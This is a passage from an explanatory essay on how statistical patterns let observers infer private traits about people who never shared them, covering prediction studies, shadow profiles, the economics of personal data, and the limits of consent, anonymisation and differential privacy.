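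They scored the classifiers by macro F1. For each of the two possible answers, F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. They then subtracted the score of a rule that always gives the more common answer. The average gain was 0.254 for gender, 0.248 for being American, 0.242 for being under 25, and between 0.204 and 0.226 for the four personality traits.

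These gains look larger than they are because they are measured against a rule that always gives the same answer. If the two groups are equally large, which the researchers aimed for but couldn't always manage, that rule has a macro F1 of only 0.33, because it scores zero on the other answer. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, a gain of 0.17. The macro F1 for gender would then be about 0.59, which means the classifier was right about roughly six comments in ten. The personality results would be even closer to a coin toss. The researchers had also searched beforehand for promising combinations of forum and trait, which inflates the averages.

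Results varied widely between forums. The largest gain, 0.443, was for identifying under-25s in a forum about bipolar disorder, and the smallest, 0.02, was for one of the personality traits in a forum for transgender men. Inference worked relatively poorly in a forum devoted to one personality type but well in forums about money, partly because people in the money forums wrote things like "I'm a single male". Agarwalla and Sayer conclude that larger models may detect such signals even better. Their results show that ordinary writing contains signs of a person's traits, but a single comment usually reveals little about its author. An observer has far more evidence about someone who has written hundreds of comments.

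### Predicting lives

All these studies test guesses about things that are already true. Predicting what will happen to someone is harder, and the best evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families, including the child's school grades at 15 and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had survey data on each child from birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables in all.

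The organisers scored the teams by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than giving everyone the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best R² for grades was 0.19, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade for every child. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark with four variables. The same paper reports that the size of the error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique.

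The problem of rare traits also affected the yes-or-no outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* reports that only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, so a model that predicted no evictions would have been right for 94% of them.

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they report a median R² of 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. For the typical outcome, the chosen model improved R² by only 0.01 over a regression with a single variable.

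A few outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to change slowly or predictably. A model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height about as well as the best model. Cantrell and colleagues caution that they used standard methods on a survey of a few thousand families, and that larger data sets or newer methods might improve the predictions.

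Other kinds of data, such as essays, can also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958. Predictions from the essays were about as accurate as those from genetic data or expert judgement, or more accurate. According to the paper, this result may not hold for today's pupils.

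Poor predictions of a person's future give only limited assurance that present facts about them will stay private. A model may fail to predict a teenager's grades in six years and still correctly infer her religion today. But the reasons the predictions failed also apply to inferences about the present.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They start from the fact that a model can't distinguish between people who have identical data. The best it can do for any of them is to predict the group's average, so its expected squared error has two parts:

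E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is what the model knows about a person, Y is the true outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The first part of the error, irreducible error, is how much outcomes differ among people with identical data. The second, learning error, is how far the model's estimate is from the true average for those people, and it is the only part a better algorithm can reduce.

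The interviews gave examples of the first. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a stable childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for the predictions. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles got much worse grades than predicted in the term being measured because he was attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered when his mother put a stop to this. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available. The two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out, but a model could not use that answer to distinguish her from other children who had chosen it.

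More detailed data would separate Hennessey from the others but would also make the second part of the error worse. Lundberg and colleagues note that even if all 12,942 variables had only two values each, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every child would be alone in her group, so a model would have too little data to estimate the group's average.

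### One person, many groups

Even when the data are simple, the estimate for a person depends on which group is used. In the health study from the first section, 30% of the 200 people who bought a product had a certain condition, compared with 5% of the 800 who didn't. Suppose the study also recorded age, and that 30% of the 200 people over 60 had the condition, compared with 5% of the 800 younger people. A model that uses only purchases and one that uses only age would be equally accurate by any overall measure. But for a 40-year-old buyer, the first model estimates a 30% chance of having the condition and the second estimates 5%.

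Each model's percentage is correct for a group she belongs to. But a person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the statistics don't determine which group is the right one to use for her. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. The natural response is to use both facts at once.

| | Number of people | Have the condition | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers over 60 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
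| Younger buyers | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Other people over 60 | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Other younger people | 650 | 10 | 1.5% |

With these numbers, her estimate becomes 20%, which neither model gave. But she also has a job, a family history and a postcode, and each would change the estimate again. Ten more yes-or-no facts would divide the 150 younger buyers among 1,024 groups, most of them empty. The observer eventually has to stop adding facts and use an average over people who differ from her in ways that may matter. Two companies that stop at different points can reach opposite conclusions about the same woman, even if both truthfully advertise the same accuracy.

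### Strong and weak cues

A conclusion about a person can depend mostly on what the observer knows about her or mostly on what he knows about her group. Bayes' rule can express the difference. The likelihood ratio is how common a cue is among people with the trait divided by how common it is among people without it. Seeing the cue multiplies the odds that someone has the trait by this ratio. The model that was 90% accurate had a ratio of 90% / 10% = 9.

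| Likelihood ratio of the cue | Chance if 2% of people have the trait | Chance if 10% have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no information) | 2% | 10% |
| 9 | 15.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 99.1% |

When the likelihood ratio is 9, the observer's answer depends mostly on which population he thinks the person comes from. The base rate hardly matters if the ratio is 1,000, and he has then learned something about this particular person.

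Priva-See produced both kinds. It inferred that one participant took Concerta from a calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". The model needed general knowledge to recognise the drug as a treatment for ADHD, but few people without a prescription would write such an entry. It also inferred that someone was a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived in the area. The participant confirmed this too, but on that evidence the model would have inferred the same about everyone living nearby, including non-members.

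Most inferences about a single person are moderately accurate. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43 between predicted and actual income. Adding the Facebook data to facts such as demographic background explained a further 6 to 16 percentage points of the variation in income. The Facebook data therefore revealed something that membership of a broad group did not, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

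At one extreme, a model may recognise an individual from their writing. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether current models can name the author of a single text. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, named 26% of 860 pseudonymous Reddit users at least once. The models also did well on private texts whose authorship had never been public, so they were probably not just repeating memorised answers. They did best with authors and material familiar from their training data. This is closer to recognising handwriting than to inferring facts from similar people, and it depends on what the person has written elsewhere.

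At the other extreme, a model has very little information about a person and guesses the rest. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people, typically a job and a hobby or two. They then asked the models to do tasks such as choosing a birthday present for the person or describing their apartment. Another model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims by whether the three facts supported them, and its labels matched a human checker's on 95% of a sample of 400.

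Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the evidence. On average, 10.5% of all claims were stereotypes, which apply a group's typical traits to the individual, and 31.1% had no basis. The share of unsupported claims was 27% for the present and 59% for the apartment, a task that could hardly be done without making things up. The study counted a claim as unsupported even if it happened to be true. When Sun and colleagues had the models check their own claims, the models that flagged the fewest unsupported claims tended to be the ones that had made the most, although with only 12 models this pattern could be due to chance.

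## How far do consent and data minimisation protect people from inference?

Consent and data minimisation limit what an organisation collects from a person. They don't limit what other people reveal about themselves, which is where the patterns come from. The argument that this undermines the individual control model of privacy has three premises:

1. Some people disclose both a sensitive attribute and the ordinary facts that go with it.
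2. The link between the two also holds for people who keep the attribute to themselves.
3. Those people leave the ordinary facts where somebody can see them.

If all three are true, the people who disclose determine what an observer can work out about everyone else. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a consenting minority forces its choice on the majority. Their example is Target's baby-shower registry. Mühlhoff adds that the people who disclose freely are often privileged and may think they have nothing to hide. For example, a gay man in a tolerant city who states his orientation on Facebook may help a model identify another gay person who would be in danger if others knew.

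The first premise is easy to accept, because even a few per cent of Facebook's users amount to millions of people. The other two need more scrutiny.

### Unrepresentative volunteers

People who volunteer a sensitive fact probably differ from people who keep quiet, so a pattern found in the first group may not hold for the second. Barocas and Nissenbaum write that one person's refusal matters less as the people who consent become a more representative sample. But even a quite unrepresentative sample can yield the right pattern.

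In the health study, 60 of 200 buyers and 40 of 800 non-buyers had the condition. Suppose half the people with the condition had refused to take part, whether or not they bought the product. The researchers would then find the condition in 30 of 170 buyers, or 17.6% instead of 30%, and in 50 of the 950 volunteers overall. If they know from hospital statistics that the true rate is 10%, they can work out that half the affected people are missing. Counting each affected volunteer twice brings the rate among buyers back to 30%.

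Suppose instead that 30 of the 60 affected buyers refused and everybody else took part. The rate among buyers is again 17.6%, but the same kind of correction raises it only to about 23%, because the missing people all bought the product.

The pattern therefore still holds if people's willingness to disclose depends on the trait alone, but becomes less reliable if that willingness depends on the cue and the trait together. Researchers often can't tell from the data which is the case. A company can instead test the pattern by acting on it and seeing whether that makes money.

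### Why one refusal changes little

If one buyer who has the condition leaves the original study, 59 of the remaining 199 buyers have it, and the rate falls from 30% to 29.6%. Anyone who later sees her buy the product will estimate her chance of having the condition at 29.6%. If a healthy buyer had left instead, the rate would have risen to 30.2%. Refusing to take part keeps a buyer's own answer from the researchers, which would have shown whether she has the condition, but it barely changes the estimate.

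A simple model shows how quickly other people's data make up for a missing person's. Suppose 40% of the variation in a trait comes from something that members of a group share, such as the town they live in, and the other 60% is particular to each person. One member has disclosed nothing about the trait. An observer who knows that she belongs to the group predicts her trait from those of n other members. As he averages over more people, their personal parts cancel out and he gets a better estimate of the shared part. The share of the variation in her trait that he can explain is

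0.4² / (0.4 + 0.6/n)

| Other members whose data he has | Variation in her trait he can explain |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 39.9% |

Most of the privacy loss comes from the first few people's data. If one of the 1,000 withdraws, the figure falls by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and if 990 withdraw, data from the remaining ten still explains 35%. But other people's data cannot explain more than 40%, however many people contribute, because it contains nothing about her personal part. Her consent still protects that part, which makes up the other 60%.

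But the ceiling can rise if the observer learns more about her, because he can then place her in a narrower group whose members have more in common.

### What friends give away

Friends are a group of this kind, and researchers have used social networks to measure how much friends reveal about each other. Social networks also make the third premise harder to escape, because somebody else can provide the cue. When people upload their phone's address book to an app, the company learns about contacts who have never signed up. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, showed that these links between members and non-members could even reveal which non-members knew each other. A shadow profile is a file that a platform assembles about someone from what her contacts provide.

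Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, tested whether a platform could infer sexual orientation this way. They used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. The profiles gave each user's gender and often whether they wanted to meet men, women or both, and the account numbers showed the order in which people joined. The researchers treated the earliest users as members and the later ones as people who had not yet joined. They trained a classifier on the members, then used it to sort the others into six groups by gender and orientation, based only on who their friends were and what those friends had disclosed.

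In one test, 60% of the users had joined and 90% of those had shared their contacts. The classifier correctly classified 52% of the non-members who had at least one friend among the members, and did better for those with more friends. But heterosexual men made up 47% of the users who had stated an interest, so guessing "heterosexual man" every time would probably have scored nearly as well.

The researchers also predicted the orientation of members who hid it, with results that differed sharply between groups. The classifier found only 2% to 4% of the lesbian users, although up to 60% of the women it labelled lesbian were correctly labelled. As more users disclosed their orientation, predictions improved much more for gay men than for straight men.

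Sarigol and colleagues conclude that once about 30% of users disclose their orientation, it hardly matters which ones do. But the researchers picked the disclosing users at random, and the "hidden" users had also stated their orientation publicly. The experiment therefore can't show that people who disclose their orientation are a good basis for inferring the orientation of people who don't, which the second premise requires.

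Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, returned to Friendster and found that network size and contact sharing each improved predictions about non-members more when the other was high.

The clearest result is that a person's location can be estimated from where their contacts live. In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) took a random sample of 1,017 Twitter users and guessed that each lived in the most common city among the people they talked to. The researchers counted only contacts who had joined Twitter before the user and had used its phone app, which they took as a sign that these contacts had shared their address books. The guess was correct 32% of the time, with a median error of 68.7 kilometres. Guesses based on random users had a median error of 6,308.9 kilometres, but that is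 easy to beat because those users came from all over the world. In the paper's regression, doubling the number of contacts reduced the error by about 29%, though with a lot of scatter.

The Friendster and Twitter studies both used people's activity after joining to identify their friends. Some of these friends may have met on the platform, in which case no address book would have linked them beforehand. The true figures for people who don't join are therefore probably somewhat lower.

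Garcia claims only that platforms could build such profiles, not that they do, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. Platforms have held some of the data needed to build them. Garcia's *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks* describes a Facebook bug that exposed private information about 6 million users in 2013. The information included email addresses and phone numbers that Facebook had gathered from other people's contact lists. Sarigol and colleagues report that Facebook defended itself by saying its members had submitted the data voluntarily.

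### The 95% figure

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) conclude in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* that 95% of the accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting a person is available from her contacts' data, without any of her own.

"Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity" estimated how often an ideal algorithm could guess a Twitter user's next word. It used about 31 million tweets from 927 users and the 15 people each user mentioned most. The estimate did not require building the algorithm. It was based on the length of the shortest run of the user's words that had not appeared in earlier tweets. Longer repeats mean more predictable writing, and a standard inequality converts the measured predictability into an upper limit on the share of words that any method could guess.

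| Earlier tweets available | Upper limit on next words guessed |
| --- | --- |
| The user's own | about 53% |
| Strangers' | 51.2% |
| Her contacts' | 60.8% |
| Her contacts' and her own | 64.0% |

The figures for contacts are extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts. In the real data, eight or nine contacts were as informative as the user's own tweets. The 95% figure is 60.8 divided by 64.0.

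By the same arithmetic, strangers provide 80% of the achievable accuracy. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects how repetitive English is and how many people tweet about the same news. Real contacts add about ten percentage points, which is still substantial. The next word someone writes is also not a sensitive attribute, and the figure is a limit for an ideal method, so it doesn't show how well actual methods perform. Bagrow and colleagues point out that the figure may not hold after someone leaves the platform, because her friends will stop talking to her there and their own tweets will change.

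### Why the price of personal data can fall towards zero

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to show how externalities, the side effects of a transaction on other people, lower the price of data. Two users are so alike that data about one reveals nearly everything about the other. The first cares little about privacy and sells her data to a platform. The second may care a great deal, but she now has almost nothing left to protect, so she will accept a very low price. Her sale likewise leaves the first user with almost nothing to protect, so the platform gets both users' data for a price of about zero.

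The users don't have to be nearly identical for this to happen. Suppose a platform would earn €100 from knowing everything about each of two users, Ann and Beth. Ann values her privacy at €50 and Beth values hers at €300. Their traits have a correlation of 0.9, so each woman's data explains 81% of the variation in the other's trait. If Ann sells, Beth can protect only the remaining 19%, which is worth €57 to her. If Beth sells, Ann's remaining 19% is worth €9.50. The platform can therefore buy both sets of data for €66.50 and earn €200. The women lose privacy that they value at €350, so the three parties together are €150 worse off than if nobody had traded. If Ann sells and Beth turns down the €57, Beth still loses €243 worth of privacy.

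If Beth valued her privacy at less than €100, the sales would be efficient, because the platform would gain more than the two women lost. The harm arises when people who don't mind sharing their data resemble people who mind very much. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, extend the idea to large groups. In their model, an intermediary pays people for data about how much they value a product, then sells the data to the producer, who uses it to set prices. Each person's payment is proportional to her contribution, meaning how much better the producer can predict demand with her data than without it. If the data are anonymised and people share 40% of the variation, as in the earlier example, the contributions are:

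| People who sell | One person's contribution, in percentage points of variation explained | All contributions added up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 54 | 108 |
| 11 | 10.7 | 117 |
| 1,001 | 0.12 | 120 |

The intermediary pays only about a ninth more in total for data from 1,001 people than for data from two, while its revenue grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. Bergemann and colleagues prove that as the group grows, the payment to each person approaches zero and the total stays below a fixed limit.

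This holds only for anonymised data, where the producer charges everybody the same price. If he can link the data to each person and charge her an individual price, the payments stay above zero however large the group is, because nobody else can supply the personal 60%. The intermediary therefore prefers to buy anonymised data, at least when the consumers are similar to begin with.

Low prices are therefore weak evidence that people don't care about privacy. But both models assume that people understand how much others have already revealed about them, and someone who clicks "accept" to get rid of a banner probably hasn't considered this. The models explain why refusing would gain her little, which isn't necessarily why she accepts.

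Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax set separately for each person could in theory restore the best outcome, but they regard it as impractical. They propose instead that a mediator alter each person's data before the platform sees them, to remove whatever reveals information about others. In the 40% example, the mediator would remove the shared part and pass on the personal part. Anonymisation does roughly the opposite, since it hides who supplied the data and leaves the shared part intact. But the mediator would need to know how everyone's data are related, and people would have to trust the mediator with that information.

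### Proxies and small samples

Data minimisation binds the organisation, so it doesn't depend on anybody's bargaining position. But an organisation that never collects a sensitive attribute may still hold proxies for it. Solove points out that food and clothing can reveal religion, supermarket purchases can reveal health, and where people eat can reveal their politics. He argues that deciding which data count as sensitive is nearly impossible when new ways of inferring things keep appearing.

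Removing one proxy often leaves others. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal* found seven studies that inferred sexual orientation from friendship networks, Facebook likes, location check-ins or photographs from a dating site. Facebook's audiences stayed heavily skewed by gender after the company removed eight profile fields from its advertising tool. A strict reading of data minimisation doesn't help much with proxies that an organisation needs. For example, a shop has to record that a customer bought unscented lotion to deliver the bottle or refund her.

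Minimisation also does little about the pattern, which an organisation can learn from a small sample. A retailer with a million customers could discard the records of 99% of them and still have 10,000 to learn from. In the health study, the researchers could delete all 1,000 rows once they knew the two percentages. A trained model can also keep a pattern after its owner deletes the data.

Once a pattern exists, its owner can apply it for purposes the volunteers never considered. In heise online's interview *AI models*, the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff discuss a model that detects depression from a person's voice. Patients might gladly help train it for use in clinics, but an employer could run it on job applicants. Ruschemeier argues that a patient who agrees or objects is unknowingly deciding for the whole community, and that no individual can make a decision that big. She and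 Mühlhoff want the law to tie each model to a specific purpose.

### What refusal can still do

Withholding cues can still help. Someone who pays cash and carries no loyalty card gives the shop little to apply its pattern to. *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms* found that social network users could hide a sensitive connection from algorithms that guess who knows whom, even without seeing the whole network. Removing a few carefully chosen friends works better than adding new ones. But unfriending people is a real sacrifice, and those people can still upload their address books.

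Refusing to share data can also reveal something about a person, though it reveals less when many people with nothing to hide refuse too. Suppose the shop offers the 1,000 people in the study a discount for sharing their purchase histories, and 100 of the 200 buyers refuse, compared with 80 of the 800 non-buyers. More than half of the 180 refusers are then buyers. If refusal has no other connection with the condition, someone who knows these numbers would estimate a refuser's chance of having it at 19%, almost twice the base rate.

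Limits on collection avoid this problem because they apply to everyone, so nobody stands out. They can be very effective when a cue has only one source. The Friendster predictions about non-members, for example, relied entirely on members' contact lists. A rule against uploading other people's details would protect non-members far better than asking each of them for consent, because a platform can hardly ask people before it knows who they are. Strict minimisation can also stop an observer from combining many weak cues to place someone in a narrow group.

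If enough people refuse to share their data, they can make the pattern harder to estimate for everyone. If 900 of the 1,000 volunteers dropped out at random, about 20 buyers would be left, and the estimated rate among them could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%. On a platform with a million users, the same 90% refusal would still leave about 20,000 buyers and an estimate accurate to within a percentage point. Refusal affects real models more than this comparison suggests, because they estimate thousands of weights instead of one percentage and so need many more examples.

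Small groups have the best chance of preventing inference by withholding their data. On Friendster, the classifier's labels for lesbian users and bisexual men were no better than the base rate until more than about 30% of users disclosed their orientation. Refusal is especially effective when it comes from people who have both the cue and the trait. If all 60 affected buyers had stayed out of the health study, the product would have looked like a sign of good health.

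Each of those 60 people would have had little reason to stay out, though, since one person's refusal moves the rate by less than half a percentage point. People would therefore need to organise a boycott, which may require them to reveal what they want to hide. Mühlhoff concludes that individuals should not be entirely free to decide what they disclose about themselves, because others bear some of the consequences. This would restrict people heavily if it stopped them from speaking openly about their illness or orientation. Rules on what companies may do with such disclosures would interfere less.

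Refusal also cannot remove patterns that are already public. The language model that inferred ADHD from a calendar entry about Concerta used the public fact that the drug treats ADHD, which no group of patients could have withdrawn.

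## Do anonymisation, differential privacy and deletion stop inference?

Anonymisation, differential privacy and deletion apply to the records of people who have shared their data. They can protect those people well, but someone who shared nothing has no record for them to protect.

### Removing names

If the researchers delete the names of their 1,000 volunteers, the records still include 200 buyers, 60 of whom have the condition. The observer's estimate for the stranger doesn't depend on the names, so it stays at 30%.

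Stricter kinds of anonymisation also change the details in each row. Under k-anonymity, the researchers blur facts such as birth dates until every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. But if everyone in such a group has the same illness, an attacker can learn a volunteer's illness without knowing which row is hers. Another rule, l-diversity, therefore limits how many people in a group may share a sensitive value. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* found that an attacker could infer private attributes about as accurately from l-diverse data as from data protected by differential privacy.

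Blurring the data enough can destroy a pattern. If the file showed only that people had bought "household goods", nobody could connect the product with the condition, but the study would also have been pointless.

### Adding noise

Under differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows.

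For example, suppose the researchers publish the number of buyers with the condition, which is 59, then publish it again after another buyer joins. If the new figure is 60, anyone who knows that she joined learns that she has the condition. The researchers can prevent this by adding random noise, usually from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one person can change the count, divided by ε. One person can change the count by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1, and about 95% of the time the noise changes the count by no more than 3. The observer already gave her a 30% chance of having the condition because she is a buyer. The noisy count can raise that to 54% at most, whereas the exact count would have made him certain.

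The stranger gets no such benefit. To estimate her risk, the observer needs the numbers of buyers with and without the condition, 60 and 140. Each volunteer appears in only one of these counts, so noise of scale 1 on each is enough for ε = 1. The published figures might be 61 and 139, which give a rate of 30.5% instead of 30%. The noise typically changes the rate by about half a percentage point, whereas the rate was already uncertain by about three points because the researchers had asked only 200 buyers.

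More noise would protect the stranger only by ruining the study. At ε = 0.01, the typical noise is about 140, more than twice the number of affected buyers. Even this much noise wouldn't protect the stranger if the data set were large. With a million volunteers in the same proportions, the error would be only about 0.05 percentage points. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang proved in general that, for a given amount of noise, the ratio of two noisy counts approaches the true share as the group grows. They conclude that if inferences of this kind count as privacy violations, differential privacy can't provide both privacy and useful data.

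### Why no useful release can prevent all inference

The inventors of differential privacy knew that it would leave such patterns intact. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed the more ambitious goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can meet this goal in general.

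They illustrate the problem with an observer who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once someone publishes the average heights of women by nationality, he can work out her height, even if the database behind those averages has no record of her.

The proof generalises this. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that more than a quarter of buyers have the condition. Somebody who has seen the data tells the observer that a particular woman has the condition if and only if more than a quarter of buyers do. The tip alone doesn't reveal whether she has it, but once the researchers publish a rate of 30%, the observer knows that she does. Any release that tells people something new can be used to decode a tip in this way. Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent this, because the person who writes the tip can use an error-correcting code.

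Dwork and Naor concede that such an observer is arguably contrived, but group inference doesn't require a strange tip. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* points out that the observer need only assume that a person's private facts are related to her age, sex and other visible traits in much the same way as they are for the people surveyed. The paper tested this on a census-like survey of 30,718 adults, using simple counts with added noise to build a basic classifier that guessed people's occupation or marital status. The classifier was about as accurate for people whose records were left out of the counts as for those whose records were included. Its accuracy fell only gradually as the noise increased, and was still better than a trivial guess at ε = 0.01.

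Because the absolute goal is impossible, differential privacy offers a relative one. Dwork and Naor write that "a bad disclosure can still occur", but a person's own data will not cause it. An insurer who consults the database may still refuse to cover Terry Gross, but her chance of getting cover would have been almost the same if her data had not been included.

In the health study, differential privacy limits the difference between the 30% estimate for a buyer and the 29.6% estimate that would have resulted if one affected buyer had stayed out of the study. It does not limit the rise from 10% to 30%. Many statisticians make the same distinction in their causal test for privacy breaches.

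### The 2021 census dispute

This reasoning was tested publicly when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. In April 2021 the bureau released trial data, made by applying the new method to the 2010 census. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined how the noise would affect the drawing of electoral districts.

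Voting rights cases often turn on how different racial groups vote, but most states' voter lists don't record race. Experts therefore estimate it from each voter's surname and address, using Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, block) ∝ P(surname | group) × P(group | block)

A block is the smallest area in the census. The symbol ∝ means that the results need scaling to add up to 100%. Suppose 10% of the people in a block are Hispanic, and a surname is 50 times as common among Hispanic people as among everyone else. The odds that a voter there with that surname is Hispanic are 50 × 10 to 90, or 500 to 90, which is a chance of about 85%.

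Kenny and colleagues tried this with first, middle and last names on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter list records race. With the ordinary 2010 figures, they misclassified 10.0% of voters. With the noisy figures, they misclassified 9.9% at ε = 12.2 and 10.3% at the stricter setting of ε = 4.5. Calling every voter white would have misclassified about 30%. They regard race as perhaps the most sensitive fact in the census, and argue that the noise made districts harder to draw but did not make race harder to predict.

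In June 2021, ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021). They called the argument a common but serious mistake, like confusing the discovery that smoking causes cancer with a leak of patients' medical records. Here, a voter's name and address correspond to smoking, and her ethnicity to the cancer risk. The prediction may change if she moves across the country, so in their view it describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity and is not about her. They concluded, "It is not a privacy compromise, it is science." They also saw the accurate predictions as a success, since differential privacy should preserve such patterns.

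The ten researchers are right about what differential privacy promises. When Kenny and colleagues revised their paper that August, they accepted that accurate predictions need not violate it. The argument about moving house is weaker, because any inference changes when the cue changes, and someone with a list of probable Hispanic voters can use it today even if those voters later move.

The experiment also has limits. Only the block figures contained the new noise, while the information about names came from unprotected sources, including voter files from six southern states (apparently North Carolina was one). The ordinary 2010 figures weren't exact either, because the bureau had already swapped some records between places to protect people. The results show that the new noise hardly affected this kind of prediction, but they don't show that the census figures alone would have been enough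 to make it.

The two sides partly disagreed about what "privacy" means. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, written mostly by Census Bureau staff, defines privacy as a person's ability to control access to information about herself, and confidentiality as an organisation's ability to prevent disclosure of what it has collected. It notes that computer scientists often say "privacy" when they mean confidentiality. The noise protected the confidentiality of the census responses. They needed that protection because, according to Bun and colleagues, the bureau's 2010 method was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three-quarters of them. But the noise gave voters no more control over what others could infer about their race.

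Some computer scientists exclude this kind of control from the outset. In *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014) distinguish individual privacy from population privacy, which someone can breach by collecting information from other members of a group. They set population privacy aside because people can't easily protect themselves from such a breach. That is a sensible limit for a mathematical definition, but the stranger still needs another safeguard, and whether the inference wrongs her is a separate, moral question.

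### Where noise does limit inference

Noise affects inference more when the numbers are small. Kenny and colleagues found this when they predicted the race of 58,253 voters, block by block, in East Ramapo, a school district in New York. The noisy figures gave much lower estimates of the share of Black and Hispanic voters, especially in blocks where these voters were the majority. The researchers then simulated thousands of ways of dividing the district. Of the plans with two majority-minority areas under the ordinary figures, 56% appeared to have only one under the noisy figures.

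Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, worked out when limiting the influence of one person's data on a published result also limits what an observer can infer about that person. They measured inference by how much the result can change the observer's belief about the person's data. The two limits are the same if people's data are independent of each other, but they can differ enormously if people resemble each other in ways the observer doesn't yet know.

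If a virus has infected either everyone or nobody in a choir of 50, and a health office publishes the number infected with noise added at ε = 1, a figure near 50 reveals that every singer was infected. Yet leaving out any one singer would have changed the count by only one. Dwork and Naor's definition extends to groups, but the guarantee for c people weakens to a factor of e^(cε). For the whole choir that factor is e^50, which is too large to protect anyone.

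The health office could instead treat the choir as a single record and add 50 times as much noise. The typical noise would be about 70, which hides the choir's infections but hardly matters to a citywide count of 20,000. Differential privacy can therefore prevent inferences that depend on a family, a workplace or another small group, if the publisher plans for it. Ghosh and Kleinberg confirm that its guarantee extends reasonably well to such inferences when each person's data are strongly related to only a few other people's. Differential privacy can't prevent inferences from a pattern that runs through the whole population, such as the link between the product and the condition, because the publisher wants to preserve that pattern.

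They also found that, for some kinds of positive correlation, a small increase in ε past a critical value can greatly increase what an observer learns. The same mathematics describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet suddenly line up. Positive correlation is common, since relatives share genes and friends tend to be alike.

### The warfarin dispute

Machine learning researchers have had much the same argument about trained models. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, based on a patient's genetic markers and other facts about the patient. They showed that an attacker with access to such a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. The attacker tries each possible marker and picks the one that best fits the patient's known dose, taking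 into account how common each marker is.

Fredrikson and colleagues reported that differential privacy prevented the attack, but the noise made the recommended doses so unreliable that the risk to patients became too high. This conflict is hard to avoid because a model must capture how genes affect the dose to recommend the right one, and an attacker can use the same relationship to infer the genes from the dose.

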